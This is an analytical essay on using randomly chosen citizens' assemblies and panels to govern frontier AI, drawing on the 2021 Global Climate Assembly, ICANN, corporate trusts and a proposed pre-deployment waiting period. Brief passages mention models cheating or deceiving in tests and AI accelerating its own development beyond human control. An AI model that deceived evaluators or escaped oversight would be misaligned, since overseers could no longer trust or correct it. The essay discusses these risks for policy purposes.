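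This method also gives the hosts a lot of power, because each one supplies all the candidates for a seat. Anyone who wanted to capture an assembly on AI would do better to approach the 100 hosts than the public.

The evaluation was not fully independent. Nicole Curato, who led it, had chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees, and her research centre was a founding partner. The evaluation is still frank about the assembly's problems, and may overstate some of them because the evaluators chose to focus their interviews on disadvantaged members, such as those with little schooling or no internet connection.

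### One member for 80 million people

With 100 places for 7.8 billion people, the assembly had about one member for every 80 million, close to the population of Germany. The table shows the result for five countries, using population shares from Curato and colleagues.

| Country | Places | Share of world population | People per place |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 18 | 18.2% | 79 million |
| India | 18 | 17.8% | 77 million |
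| United States | 5 | 4.3% | 66 million |
| Ethiopia | 1 | 1.5% | 118 million |
| Singapore | 1 | 0.07% | 5.5 million |

Japan and Mexico, with more than 120 million people each, had no member at all.

If the aim is to learn what people in general think, the ratio of assembly members to population hardly matters. A random sample of 100 has a margin of error of about 10 points, whether it comes from one city or the whole world. If 70 of the 100 members of a properly random assembly backed a proposal, most of the world's people would probably back it too after hearing the same evidence.

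The ratio matters much more to anyone who wants a particular group to be represented. A purely random draw of 100 people has a 37 per cent chance (0.99^100) of missing a group that makes up 1 per cent of humanity, or about 80 million people. For a nation of 10 million, the chance of having no member is 88 per cent, and an assembly would need about 2,400 members to cut it to 5 per cent. In 2021 the draw missed Haiti, the Bahamas and the Pacific islands, which are among the places that climate change threatens most.

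Global scale also weakens Landemore's argument that people can accept a lottery because everyone has an equal chance of serving. If a new assembly of 100 people met every year for 60 years, an adult's chance of serving would be about one in a million. It is hard to see why such a small chance, even if equal, would reconcile anyone to a decision they hated.

The members did not speak for their countries. The organisers said that each member represented only himself or herself, and that only the group as a whole resembled humanity. Ethiopia's 118 million people had not authorised the single Ethiopian member to speak for them, and another draw might have picked someone who disagreed with that member on everything.

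### Thirteen languages

The members spoke at least 13 languages, and 64 per cent of them needed an interpreter. They met mostly in groups of four to six, with English as the common language. A member who spoke only Hindi would talk to the host or an interpreter sitting alongside, who repeated the point in English. Other interpreters then translated it into the other members' languages.

Interpretation lost much of what members said. One evaluator watched members talk at length and then heard the interpreter reduce it to a single sentence. A member from South Asia who understood Hindi noticed that the man interpreting for a Hindi speaker was giving his own opinions instead of hers. Several members felt intimidated because they didn't speak English, and thought that those who did dominated the discussion. AI translation has improved greatly since 2021 and could now reduce the dependence on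 interpreters.

Language also affected the quota for opinion. The organisers wanted about a third of members who did not see climate change as a global crisis, and they got 32 per cent. Yet hardly anybody in the discussions doubted that climate change was real or urgent. *The Global Climate Assembly* (De Pryck, Chalaye and colleagues, 2025) points out that the words "global" and "crisis" can mean different things in translation, so somebody who answered no was not necessarily a sceptic. A quota for people who think AI is "moving too fast" could fail in the same way.

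The experts may have narrowed the debate further. The committee that advised on the evidence chose to focus on what the world could do within five years, which left little room for critics of economic growth. Five of its nine members worked in Europe or North America. The assembly's members discussed cutting emissions far more than adapting to a hotter climate, although adaptation is a pressing concern in many poor countries. Many of them treated the sessions as a class and the facilitators as teachers, and one facilitator complained that people mostly repeated the text they had been given. Some of this may be unavoidable when people first meet a subject as complicated as the climate or AI.

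Taking part was also much harder for some members than for others. One woman in South America travelled 12 kilometres by motorbike to reach her host and interpreter, then rode back for a night shift in a restaurant kitchen. Every member received $600, which was more than two months' income in some countries, but those in places with poor infrastructure had to spend part of it on equipment or a safe place to connect.

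### What it cost and what it changed

The organisers received $972,535 in 2021, mostly from charitable foundations, according to their own report, Global Assembly (2022). That is about $9,800 per member, more than Climate Assembly UK cost but far less than the French assembly. The true cost was probably higher, because the organisers relied partly on volunteers.

The members met for 68 hours between October and December 2021 and wrote a "People's Declaration", which they approved clause by clause by majority vote. It called on governments to enforce the Paris climate agreement, share the burden according to countries' means and past emissions, and add a right to a healthy environment to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Some members presented a draft in Glasgow on the first day of COP26, that year's UN climate talks. The assembly approved the final version on 18 December, five weeks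 after the talks ended.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the British minister who chaired the talks both praised the assembly. De Pryck and colleagues looked for more concrete effects, such as a country endorsing the declaration, a new agenda item or a formal decision, and found none. Mellier and Wilson also accept that the assembly's influence on institutions was probably limited.

The main reason seems to be that no government or UN body had asked for the assembly's advice, so none had to answer it. The organisers had wanted this, because they valued independence and expected institutions to ignore citizens unless pressured. The question was also broad, which led to general statements that negotiators arguing over the wording of a clause could not easily use.

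### The stag hunt

Landemore, Tang and Andrew Sorota had already argued for governing AI through randomly chosen citizens in their 2023 article *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. In Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore described the ideal version as meetings in as many countries as possible, then a global assembly, and preferably local referendums as well. But she doubted there was enough time for this.

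The 2026 proposal responds to a more specific problem. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower progress in AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, argue that these calls will not stop the race, because no company or country wants to slow down alone. American companies and officials say China would win if they slowed down. The two governments have similar fears about each other.

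Landemore and Tang compare the situation to a stag hunt, a story from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A party of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the others go hungry. All of them would rather have the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he doubts that the others will stay.

To illustrate how much trust this takes, suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4 to a company, racing is worth 3 whatever the others do, and slowing down while any rival races is worth nothing. If the company thinks the others will all slow down with probability p, slowing down is worth 4p on average, so it should slow down only if p is above 75 per cent. With one rival that is 95 per cent reliable, p is well above that threshold. With six such rivals acting independently, p is 0.95^6, or about 74 per cent. The company would then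 race, even though everybody wanted to slow down and almost certainly meant it.

On this view, the companies need assurance, not force, to slow down. Landemore and Tang say this assurance requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which would help with verification. But the companies engage these evaluators and set the risk limits themselves, so a rival government has little reason to rely on the evaluators' reports. Landemore and Tang therefore want a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of the companies and national governments.

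The argument depends on the players preferring a shared slowdown to winning. If being the only one to race were worth 5 in the example, a company would do better to race even if it were certain that its rivals would hold back. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and assurance does not solve it. A trustworthy witness might even make things worse by confirming that the company could win.

Some evidence suggests that the companies are in a stag hunt. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies describe intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone and ask the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace. President Trump's remarks suggest that his government is not in one. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters in September, as Hendrix (2026) reports in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*. The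 signatories also write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If they are, a small lead may soon be worth much more than it is now, which would push the companies towards a prisoner's dilemma too.

### Would Washington and Beijing trust it?

A randomly chosen assembly has some advantages as a neutral party. Most of its members would come from countries with no frontier AI company, and nobody would know who the members were until shortly before it met. De Pryck and colleagues cite an older argument by John Dryzek and others that the United States and China would find such an assembly less threatening than an elected world parliament, because it would not compete with Congress or put pressure on China to hold elections.

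But the American and Chinese governments would probably both reject such an assembly. In one like the 2021 assembly, Americans would hold five of the 100 seats and could not block anything. Trump said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" AI (Kornbluh, 2026, *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*). China seems more willing to talk, and in July 2026 it held a high-level meeting on AI governance in Shanghai with representatives of dozens of countries (Tech Policy Press, *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*). But hosting a meeting of governments is very different from accepting the judgement of a body that no government controls.

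Rivals also may not need a neutral witness. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to destroy their medium-range missiles, each sent its own inspectors to the other's bases. A government may well trust its own experts more than 100 strangers, who would need experts anyway to tell whether a data centre was training a forbidden model.

An assembly is better suited to deciding what the limits should be, because that depends on how much risk people are willing to accept. Inspectors whom both governments trust could then check that companies stay within those limits. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that an assembly could also set bounds in advance for officials who must act quickly in an emergency, and judge afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. This would give an assembly a smaller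 but more realistic role than Landemore and Tang have in mind.

### Could every member speak freely?

China, Russia and Iran had 21 of the 100 places in 2021. Curato and colleagues report that hosts in authoritarian countries struggled to approach strangers about a political event online. In some of these countries, official approval for such an event takes at least a year, and the regional organisers had to get legal advice on how to pay the hosts.

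They do not report that any government told members what to say. But climate is a fairly safe subject in most countries, and the assembly had no power, so governments had little reason to interfere. Governments would have a very strong reason to interfere with an assembly that could slow down their country's most important technology.

If the Chinese government directed its 18 members and the other 82 split evenly, the vote would be 59 to 41 in favor of the government's position. A secret ballot and interpreters who live abroad and do not know the members would help. But the members' families would still live in China, and a person who is afraid to speak can't contribute much to a discussion even if the vote is secret.

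Leaving out authoritarian countries would solve this problem but defeat the assembly's purpose, which is to represent humanity. It would also give the Chinese government a good reason to ignore the assembly. The organisers could instead publish the results with and without the members from countries where people cannot speak freely. If the two sets of results agreed, it would be hard to blame the outcome on intimidation.

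### What would make a company comply?

In a true stag hunt, a company would follow the assembly's pace because it wanted to, as long as it believed the others would too. This could work for a while among companies whose leaders have already said they want to slow down. But it would be fragile, because one company changing its mind could give all the others a reason to leave.

Public pressure might help hold the companies to it. Hendrix compared five national polls from 2026, in which 55 to 77 per cent of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The questions differed, and telling a pollster that AI should slow down is much easier than giving up a useful product. Still, a company that defied a well-known assembly on this subject would probably be defying most of its American customers too.

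An assembly on AI would first have to become well known. Curato and colleagues found only 56 online articles in English about the 2021 Global Assembly. Without publicity or legal force, an assembly independent of governments would have no more influence over an AI company than the Global Assembly had over the climate negotiators.

Speed is another difficulty. The 2021 assembly took about five months from the lottery for places to the final declaration, and the organisers were too rushed to improve the teaching materials. Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late* describes a much faster option: AI companies would use their own models to put the same questions to hundreds of millions of people within a week. That would give up the independence that Landemore and Tang consider essential, since the companies would be running a consultation about themselves.

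### The Citizens' Track at the United Nations

Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign with about 30 supporting organisations, is trying to avoid the Global Assembly's main mistake by getting an official role first. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Iswe Foundation, which helped to found the Global Assembly. The campaign wants to put citizens' deliberation "at the heart of international AI governance", and its main target is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss the subject.

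The campaign launched a white paper in July 2026, around the time of the Dialogue's meeting in Geneva. At the end of that month it was publishing recommendations on how the next Dialogue could support a citizens' track, so the UN had probably not yet agreed to one. Even if the UN agrees, the Dialogue is a forum for discussion and can't order companies to do anything.

In September the campaign held workshops to design a toolkit for "community assemblies", which local groups would run themselves. The Global Assembly tried these in 2021, and about 1,300 people in at least 41 countries took part. They are a cheap way to get many more people talking about AI, but the participants select themselves, as ICANN's voters did.

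### Is ICANN a model for AI?

Unlike a worldwide assembly, ICANN has a permanent staff, a steady income and contracts with the companies it oversees. In March 2026, two people who know ICANN well argued about whether AI should have a similar institution.

Charles Mok, a researcher at Stanford, once chaired ICANN's organisation for internet users in the Asia-Pacific region. In CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?*, he argued that ICANN had succeeded because of unusual circumstances. The US government wanted to hand over the job, everyone needed a single system of names, and the fees for those names could pay for public participation. None of these conditions holds for AI, and most countries want a choice of systems instead of a single one. Mok thought the lesson worth keeping was to share power and make decisions from the bottom up.

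Sophia Bekele, whose company fought ICANN for the right to run the .africa domain, replied in CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*. She thought Mok was recommending ICANN as a model. He answered that he had meant the opposite, and she pointed to a 2024 post in which he had called it a "potential model". By the end they agreed that ICANN is not a model for AI, though they still disagreed about how well it works. Mok values that ICANN included civil society from the beginning, which he says AI governance has not done.

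Bekele's evidence comes from ICANN's independent reviews, in which an outside panel decides whether the board has broken its own rules. Her company won its review but never got .africa. Another applicant, she writes, won a review and $235,000 in fees, but ICANN still refused its applications for domain endings. Bekele has an obvious interest in the matter, and a few cases can't show how often the reviews fail. But an assembly on AI could easily have the same gap if its founders agree on how it will reach a decision but not on what a company must do when the decision goes against it.

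## Which frontier AI decisions the public could bind, and how

AI companies were free to ignore the answers they received in the public consultations they have run so far. Public input is binding only if a decision-maker has a legal or contractual duty to follow it, or at least to answer it before acting. Such a duty is more practical for decisions about a chatbot's tone, which a company can change at any time and explain in public, than for decisions about releasing a new model. A company may have only a few weeks to make a release decision, and the test results may be too dangerous to publish.

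### Five kinds of decision

The entries on time, secrecy and expertise in this table are rough judgements, because companies differ and publish little about how they decide.

| Decision | Time available | Secrecy needed | Expertise needed | Who decides now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default behaviour, such as how a chatbot discusses politics | Months, and easy to revise | Little | Little | Company staff |
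| Acceptable risk, such as what chance of a disaster should stop a release | Months or years, if decided in advance | Little | High for estimating a risk, low for judging whether it is worth taking | Mostly companies, in their safety frameworks |
| Release of a particular model | Days or weeks | High, since results may reveal security flaws or dangerous methods | High | Usually company executives, though governments sometimes step in |
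| Pace of training | Weeks or months for one model, longer for a general rule | Some, to protect training methods | High for measuring progress, lower for choosing a limit | Companies |
| Sharing of gains, such as taxes or payments to people who lose work | Years | Little | Some economics | Legislatures, plus companies and their foundations for what they give away |

How much risk to accept looks like the best decision to open to binding public input. An expert may estimate that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of helping somebody cause a disaster, but nobody can determine whether that chance is worth taking just from knowing how models work. An assembly could also set the limit in public, months before any model reached it. California and New York law already requires frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they evaluate catastrophic risks, according to Anthropic's *Policy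 on the AI Exponential*, but the public has no say in what the framework contains.

Release decisions are much harder to open to the public. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designated alternative decides by default whether a model is safe enough, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*. Anthropic's prospectus doesn't make clear who has the final say there. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The department cited national security without saying what the concern was. Officials can therefore already override a company's decision about who may use a model, but voters had no part in the order.

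Sharing the gains from AI is ordinary politics, which elected legislatures have handled for centuries. Anthropic has proposed wage insurance, capital accounts and a larger safety net, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), but only a legislature can tax people to pay for them. Companies also control some of the money. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation held a stake worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 and gave about $41 million in grants that year, or roughly $1 for every $4,000 it held (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). Most of that wealth is in shares, so the foundation couldn't simply have spent it. But it could let a citizens' assembly choose some of its grants, which would be a cheap and fairly safe way to test binding public input.

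### Laws, licences and ballots

A statute is the strongest route, because courts can enforce it against every company in the country. It could, for instance, require companies to stay within a risk limit chosen by an assembly and set fines for exceeding it. A weakly written statute achieves less. Mongolia's, for example, requires parliament to hold a deliberative poll before amending parts of the constitution, but lets it ignore the result.

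A licence is more flexible. Suppose a law forbids anyone to train models above a certain capability without a licence. The regulator can then attach conditions, such as waiting for a public panel to report, and suspend the licence of a company that breaks them. It can also change the conditions as the technology changes, without asking the legislature for a new law each time. But the same flexibility lets a regulator that has grown close to the industry quietly drop a condition.

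*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes something close to a licence, though without a public panel. According to a newsletter post in *AI* (Parekh, 2026), the plan would let government or licensed testers block both releases and internal training. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

A duty to answer publicly is milder, since a company could reject the public's advice as long as it gave reasons. Ostbelgien's parliament already has such a duty towards its citizens' assemblies. The duty would work better if a company couldn't use its new model until it had answered every recommendation, because a slow or evasive reply would then delay the model's use.

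A referendum lets voters decide a question directly. The United States has no national referendum, but Californians can put a law on the ballot by petition, and Anthropic and OpenAI are based there. California's legislature normally can't amend such a law without the voters' approval, so the law would be harder to undo than ICANN's promise of elections, which the board could cancel. A referendum could settle a general rule, such as whether frontier companies need a licence, but it would not work for judging individual models.

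Congress could still override, or preempt, a Californian law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that a frontier developer's blueprint of June 2026 proposed copying several state AI laws into federal law and then preempting the states. This would extend rules that now cover only a few states to the whole country, but it would also stop voters from writing an AI law directly. Amodei wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards, with states free to go further in most areas, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026).

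### Anthropic's trust

Without a law, the public could have a say in an AI company's decisions only through the company's own rules. The most obvious way is to give the public seats on the board, as ICANN did, but ICANN's users had only five of the nineteen seats, so they could argue but not decide. Anthropic has already given an outside body more power over its board than ICANN's users ever had.

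Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Its special class of share lets it elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that a normal company's directors answer only to its stockholders, while the public has no way to make the company pay for harm the public suffers. The trust is meant to give most of the directors a reason to weigh that harm.

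The trustees' power is indirect. They can replace directors, who can replace the chief executive, but they have no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. The founders also have their own share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trust agreement isn't public, as loops (2026) notes in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how easily the trust could be overruled.

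The public does not choose the trustees. Anthropic's board picked the first five, and the trustees now choose their successors in consultation with Anthropic. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

Changing how the trustees are chosen would turn the trust into a form of public control. If a citizens' assembly appointed three of the five trustees, and the trust decided by majority, the assembly would indirectly control four of the seven board seats. This would go further than most people want, and the three trustees would be an obvious target for capture because they could choose most of the board of one of the world's most valuable companies.

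Anthropic's employee shares suggest a more modest version. Their holders have no right to profits and can vote on only a few matters. A company could issue a similar share to a public body, with a vote only on decisions such as raising the company's risk limits. This would give the public a veto over the decisions where it has the best claim to one, but not over prices or hiring. The company would have to agree, and the public body would need protection against later changes to the company's charter.

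### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and its foundation still appoints and removes every director of the commercial company. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. Anthropic's trust has no power to halt the release of a particular model.

OpenAI accepted these terms partly because it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, to let it restructure without a legal fight. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records California's part of the deal. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed the original plan, says in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the two officials secured 20 concessions. In its view, the most important is that the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission,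 and not shareholders' profits, when making safety and security decisions.

Voters elect the attorneys general of California and Delaware, so their authority over OpenAI is probably the closest thing to binding public control over a frontier company's release decisions. They had that authority only because of OpenAI's history as a charity, and couldn't have demanded the same from Anthropic.

The people who hold this power are mostly the same people they are supposed to check. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), written by critics, reports that nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The agreement with Delaware required at least two foundation directors, including the committee's chair, not to sit on the company's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), and OpenAI has met that minimum. Reserving some of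 the foundation's seats for an assembly's nominees would be a small legal change, and it would place them on a body that can already stop a release.

### A 90-day wait, day by day

Amodei's plan includes a waiting period before a company can use a much more capable model to help build the next one. He suggests 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself, as reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). The wait is meant to keep AI from speeding up its own development so much that people lose control of it.

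Suppose a law required a public body to decide, during this wait, whether the company may start using the model for research when the wait ends. The timetable below starts when training ends, on day 0. It is optimistic and assumes that the online vote has a sound voter register from the start.

| Days | Newly drawn assembly | Standing panel | Online vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–14 | Organisers agree the question and post invitations | Members read the evaluators' first report and meet for a weekend | Organisers publish the question and the evidence |
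| 15–30 | People reply, and organisers draw the members | Evaluators run extra tests that members ask for | Both sides campaign |
| 31–45 | Members arrange time off and read the briefing | Members meet again, vote and publish reasons | Ten days of voting, then a count |
| 46–60 | First weekend | The company answers or appeals | Officials check complaints of fraud |
| 61–75 | Second weekend | – | – |
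| 76–90 | Third weekend, vote and the company's answer | – | – |

Ninety days would be barely enough time for a new assembly, and 60 would be too few. Mongolia and South Korea each needed about three months for their deliberative polls. A single postal delay or a dispute over the experts would use up all the spare time.

An online vote can be quick only once voters are registered. In ICANN's election, voting took ten days, but registration took 158. In a vote on frontier AI, voters would see only what evaluators could publish, and a company with billions of dollars at stake would have a month to campaign.

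A standing panel could decide within 60 days, because its members would already have been selected, trained and security-checked. With a 14-day wait, it could meet once, and only if the evaluators had started work before the model's training ended. Amodei's plan would help, since it requires a risk assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use.

The workload could be heavy. If six companies each trained two such models a year, each case took two weekends, and the same people heard every case, they would give up 24 weekends a year. Drawing 50 members by lottery for each case from a trained pool of 200 would reduce this to an average of six weekends per member and make it harder to bribe members in advance.

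The law would also have to specify what happens if the panel runs out of time. Letting the company go ahead would reward it for handing over documents late. Making it wait until the panel votes would encourage it to cooperate, but a deadlocked panel could then delay it indefinitely. A single 30-day extension, after which the regulator decides, seems a reasonable compromise.

### What evaluators could show the panel

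Panel members can't inspect a model, so they would depend on people who can, such as embedded evaluators. These are outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access, much as bank supervisors do inside large banks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has had this role at Anthropic since October 2026. In November it reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times.

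A panel would need figures like that. If AI help doubles the speed of research, people have half as long to notice a problem before the next model arrives. A panel would also want to know how much more the new model would speed up research, whether it had cheated or deceived anyone in tests, and how easily someone could steal it. Anthropic says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems during a recent delay. An evaluator could tell the panel how many were serious, since the total could include thousands of trivial ones.

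Suppose an earlier assembly had decided that a company must wait the full 90 days if AI was more than doubling the speed of its research. METR's figure of "nearly twice" would fall just below that limit, but a slightly different way of measuring could put it above. Whoever chose the method would then have almost as much power as the assembly that chose the limit, so the assembly should approve the method too, or at least hear from evaluators who disagree about it.

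Companies still control some of what evaluators can publish. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. A panel can't tell whether a redacted paragraph would have changed its mind. A law could let a regulator read the full report and tell the panel whether the missing parts matter. The law could also have the regulator appoint the evaluators, so that their access doesn't depend on the company they assess.

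### Too technical, too fast or too secret?

People who would leave these decisions to experts are right that fifty people chosen by lottery can't work out whether a model could help make a biological weapon. But the panel can hear evaluators disagree about it and decide how much doubt to accept, much as juries do with medical evidence. Participants in Texas and South Korea dealt with hard questions about electricity this way. A panel couldn't catch a mistake that all the experts shared, though, which is possible with a technology this new.

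Speed is a stronger objection. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. If a model starts behaving dangerously, officials or company staff have to be able to switch it off the same day, under rules set in advance. Restarting the model is less urgent, so a panel could reasonably have a say in that decision.

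A waiting period gives the public time to decide, but it also slows the company down. Anthropic recently delayed training its next model by six weeks, which Amodei called very substantial when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A 90-day wait would set research back by less than 90 days, because researchers could keep using the older model. If the new model would double their speed, the work they did during the wait would have taken 45 days with it, so they would lose only the other 45. A company that waited alone might still fall behind, so the rule has to cover its rivals too.

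Secrecy is a manageable problem because a panel needs to know how dangerous a model is and how sure the evaluators are, but not how to build the model or carry out an attack it might assist. Members could read sensitive results in a secure room after a background check. The check would exclude some people, perhaps including immigrants and those with criminal records, and make the panel less like the public. Outsiders would also have to take some of the panel's reasons on trust. These drawbacks are reasons to use secret evidence only in the few release decisions that need it, and to decide risk limits entirely in the open.

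### Elected legislatures and the 2026 elections

Elected legislatures have a better claim than any panel to make the basic rules. Voters choose legislators and can vote them out, which they can't do with panel members drawn by lottery. Legislators also have to weigh AI against everything else a government does, and they can raise taxes and make conduct a crime. Any binding powers a panel has should therefore come from a legislature, which could take them back by an open vote.

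A legislature can't decide about each model itself. Once it passes a law, an agency or a company will make those decisions, so the practical choice is whether officials and executives should make them alone or with a panel. The panel's members would be unelected, but so are jurors, and few people think juries are undemocratic for that reason.

A legislature has to pass the law first. In the United States, Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January, as Parekh notes in a second post. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that groups campaigning for AI safety had done well and the industry's groups poorly, and that strong legislation had become much more likely. President Trump would still have to sign it, or two-thirds of both houses would have to override his veto, which would take many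 Republican votes. Trump may accept some parts of Amodei's plan more readily than others, since Amodei points out that a White House accord has already backed steps similar to embedded evaluators.

The elections are weaker evidence of what the law should contain. Transformer found little sign that AI decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. A voter who chose a Democrat because of electricity bills hasn't expressed a view on whether a waiting period should last 14 days or 90. Congress will have a general mandate to act on AI, but it could still learn a good deal from an assembly about how much risk people will accept.

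Binding input wouldn't have to replace the courts either. In a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei argues that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from being sued for the harm it causes. The same should apply to a panel's approval. Otherwise companies would have a strong reason to seek approval as protection from lawsuits, and 50 members of the public would have given up other people's right to compensation.

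### Other countries' companies

An American law would bind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but not a company in China. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of their Chinese rivals. A wait that delayed them by 45 days would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead, and the loss would grow if the wait applied to every new model. This is a reason to keep waits short and seek an agreement with China, but not a reason to have no rule, because the American companies could wait briefly and still be ahead.

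Countries without frontier companies have some power over release. They can forbid a company to sell a model to their residents unless it meets their conditions, and the European Union's AI Act applies to foreign companies in this way. The threat of losing a large market can make a company comply. But banning sales of a model doesn't stop anyone from training it, and the people of India or Nigeria would live with the consequences of an American decision about the pace of AI development without having voted for anyone who made it. A worldwide assembly could represent them, but no court could yet enforce its decisions. Until one can, an American panel could hear witnesses from other countries or reserve some of its seats for their residents.
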